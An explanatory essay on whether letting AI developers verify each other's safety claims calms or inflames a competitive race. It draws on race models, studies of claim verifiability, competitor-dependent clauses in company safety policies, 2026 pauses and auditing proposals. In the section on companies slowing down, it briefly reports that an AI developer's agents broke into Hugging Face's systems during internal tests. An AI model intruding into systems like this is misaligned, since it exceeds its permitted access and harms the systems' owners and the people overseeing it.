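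AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted the agencies to give guidance, such as telling companies in advance whether they would challenge a plan. One expert recalled that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Brundage and colleagues similarly warned in 2020 that companies must not use verifiable claims as cover for practices that hurt consumers.

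## Has the argument held up?

Brundage and colleagues expected AI companies to compete more safely if they could check one another's promises. Theorists have found that information about competitors can also make a race more dangerous, depending on what the information is about.

### When competitors know each other's strength

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a competitor's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the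 teams. If *e* is 1, a competitor's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

The authors then worked out how much safety the teams would choose if each made its best response to the others. With two teams, the answers are short (*s* can't go above 1):

- If nobody knows any capability, even their own, both teams choose *s* = μ/(2*e*).
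- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*).
- If everyone knows both capabilities, the winner chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead.

Putting numbers into the paper's formulas gives these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity *e* | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
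| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

With full information, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If it were more careful, the second team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take big risks, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. At high μ that happens less often than a close race, which is why full information is more dangerous than partial information in the first two rows. In the last row, where skill matters little and each team benefits somewhat from the other's success, full information is safer than partial information, but having no information is safest in every row.

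The result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule with one that allows for luck. In their two-state model, a state whose score is *k* ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)). They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. The 2013 model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

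When capabilities are public knowledge, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut their precautions to win. This second effect weakens as luck matters more, because cutting precautions then improves the odds by less. In the main numerical example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below.

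It is hard to say how decisive a race to develop AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one than when developers have to search widely for an idea that works. Successive language models look more like iterations, so the pessimistic result may apply to today's leading developers better than its extreme assumption suggests.

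The later model also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This seems closer to AI, where the second company to finish usually releases its product too. In the model, both sides choose less safety as the loser's system accounts for more of the total risk, because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

### A competitor's care and a competitor's lead

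Both models vary what competitors know about capability, but neither lets a team see how careful its competitor is before choosing its own level of safety. The 2020 argument is mostly about care. In the two-company game, evidence that one company is careful can make it rational for the other to be careful too. Evidence that a competitor is two months from finishing doesn't show how careful it is, but may reveal that the race is close. The models therefore don't refute the argument, though they show a side effect that Brundage and colleagues would want to avoid.

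An inspection of a developer's safety practices may also reveal how advanced its work is, and this is hard to avoid. A developer that publishes the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities shows that it ran the tests, but also roughly how good its model is. Precise measurement of a project's computing power, one of the ten mechanisms in the 2020 report, would reveal more to competitors about the project's scale than about its safety.

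An example using the 2013 model shows why the combination matters. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.8, so its score is 0.4. A competitor with a capability of 1.0 that learns both numbers knows it can win by setting its own safety just below 0.6. If it learned only that the leader was careful, it couldn't calculate how far to cut. An auditor who told competitors only whether a company had met a standard would help with this problem and with antitrust law. Keeping everything secret would not help, since Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

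### Does talk of a race create one?

Another objection is that people who describe AI development as a race help to start one. A company that keeps hearing that its competitors will cut corners becomes less confident that they will cooperate, whatever they are doing. The 2020 report may have slightly weakened that confidence by warning about a race to the bottom.

Some historical evidence supports the argument. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. They also describe the American and Soviet race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. When the Americans learned in 1961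 that this forecast had been wrong, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

The missile case also suggests a natural reply, that checking is meant to calm a race. Khrushchev's boast was damaging because nobody in Washington could test it, and an inspector who counted four missiles might have slowed the American programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead conclude that the Americans might have held back if the Soviets had proved they were far ahead. Both lessons are guesses about what would have happened, and both concern a rival's strength rather than its caution. The reply also has a practical weakness, because showing that a competitor isn't racing takes time and access, while anyone can claim that it is.

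Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, agree with the 2020 report that a race tempts developers to misrepresent their systems and overstate their commitment to responsible principles. But they argue that existing technical methods for making AI verifiable rest on systematic fallacies, which leave loopholes for dishonest developers and lead people to trust the process when they shouldn't. This is a serious problem for the race argument, because false reassurance raises a competitor's trust as much as true reassurance. Paris and colleagues still support verification but want it to combine technical and non-technical processes. The 2020 report's mix of institutions, software and hardware is at least a move in that direction.

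### How many claims can outsiders check?

The argument matters in practice only if developers' claims are hard to check, and they still are. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined whether an outsider could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only what the developer had released alongside each claim. Judged on six criteria, only 21%, or about 13, were directly verifiable. Most of the failures came from ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, or lack of access to the developer's test setting. The 2020 authors thought vague wording was perhaps the most critical obstacle.

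Chaudhury describes the audit as a proof of concept. It covers only about five claims per developer and uses a scoring scheme made for the purpose. Even if the claims were a random sample, the margin of error would be roughly ten percentage points either way. A claim that failed could still be true, and an auditor with inside access might be able to confirm it.

A larger study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, reached a somewhat higher figure by a different method. Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 model descriptions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project, and found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. The 38.1% isn't directly comparable with the smaller study's figure, since a claim can have decent support without giving an outsider enough detail to repeat the test. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported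 and 28.1% unsubstantiated, which is awkward for the 2020 project because safety was its main concern.

Promises about conduct are little better. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores 16 companies on eight commitments made in 2023, using only what the companies have disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was 52%. On protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company scored zero if it had published nothing that earned a point, even if it protected its weights well, so a competitor reading the public record couldn't tell a secure company from a careless one.

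These studies show that the condition Brundage and colleagues worried about has persisted, but none of them tests whether companies cut corners because they couldn't check on each other.

### Safety promises that depend on competitors

Some of the best evidence comes from the companies' own safety policies. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, in April 2025, it wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". The conditions are that it first confirms that the risks have really changed, announces the adjustment publicly, assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

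Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced a policy under which it had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

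Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

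| Situation | What the company would have to know | What it says it would do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | How risky the system is and how the competitor protects it | Possibly adjust its own requirements, under four conditions |
| Anthropic: it is in the lead | That no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
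| Anthropic: its competitors are careful | That all competitors with such models can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic: a competitor has a much better safeguard | That the safeguard works and would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Under these commitments, Anthropic needs evidence about competitors' capabilities to know that it leads, and evidence about their safety to match the careful ones. It concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a situation applies. It adds that if other developers invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety, commitments like these may help avoid an inadvertent race to the bottom. The 2020 report makes a very similar argument.

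Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors matters most for the argument. Anthropic says it would act differently if it had evidence that a competitor was being careful, whereas a company that would always exploit a careful competitor would not. If Anthropic means this, it is in the kind of game where better information can help. But an outsider could hardly catch it breaking the commitment, because the commitment depends on Anthropic's own best efforts to assess its competitors.

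The appendix doesn't commit Anthropic to delaying when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the 2013 model predicts the greatest danger. The company says only that it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

The clauses show that two leading developers make some of their caution depend on what others do, or at least want the freedom to do so. They are weaker evidence that developers do this because promises can't be checked. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless competitors went ahead, had "not yet arisen". It was therefore responding to what it expected competitors to do, which fits the 2020 argument and the objection about race talk equally well. A company might also blame its competitors for a change it wanted to make anyway.

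### Two companies that slowed down

The race argument would be seriously weakened if companies readily slowed down without knowing that others would follow. Two recent cases look a little like this. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described growing risks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests and early evidence suggested that its coming model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company was also preparing a new version of its framework, so the clause about competitors may change.

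Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

Both decisions count against a crude version of the argument, in which competition always wins. They count less against the cooperation paper's version, in which competition is one pressure among several and a company also loses if its own system causes a disaster. The pauses were also limited. Two weeks after OpenAI announced its pause, its *Path to Astra* set out the safeguards for Astra. Anthropic's pause applies to general release, and a company can keep developing a model it doesn't sell.

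They also differ in how easily a competitor could check them. If Anthropic released a new advanced model, competitors would notice. OpenAI's pause concerned an internal training run, which outsiders can't see without special access.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treats restraint by one developer as enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act collectively and for governments to change incentives and make monitoring easier. These proposals are close to the remedies Askell and colleagues proposed in 2019, although both companies would also benefit from rules that slowed their competitors.

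### From publishing more to letting auditors in

Brundage has since left OpenAI and works at AVERI, an institute concerned with AI auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper he led, shares seven authors with the 2020 report, including Yoshua Bengio. Its other authors include Robert Trager, who co-wrote the model of decisive races.

By then, the law had begun to require some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the EU's AI Act has a code of practice for general-purpose models. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices align with both.

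In the auditing paper, Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone can't produce well-calibrated trust in the most advanced developers. Many of the relevant details are confidential for good reason, and interpreting them takes expertise. They also think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work, given how self-checking has gone in other industries. They want independent auditors to examine non-public material, including the insides of models, training processes, records of computing power and interviews with staff.

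Auditing was one of ten mechanisms in the 2020 report and is the centre of the 2026 plan. Auditors would examine the whole company rather than single products, including systems it uses only internally, which can do harm before any release, as the Hugging Face break-in later showed. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies, and a separate body could withdraw their accreditation, which partly answers the demand in the 2021 *Science* article for auditors people can trust.

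The plan still depends a good deal on incentives. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies that want public contracts to undergo audits and carry explicit insurance for AI risks. A developer that expects neither requirement to matter much would have less reason to allow audits, and its competitors would learn little about it.

Auditors also can't yet do everything the race argument requires. The paper recommends the lowest of its four levels of assurance as a baseline, and the second level as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. At the second level, auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues judge the third and fourth levels infeasible for now, and only the fourth is meant to rule out serious deception. Until the fourth level is feasible, an audit can give some reassurance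 to a developer that fears a competitor is secretly cutting corners, but a competitor determined to hide its conduct might still pass.
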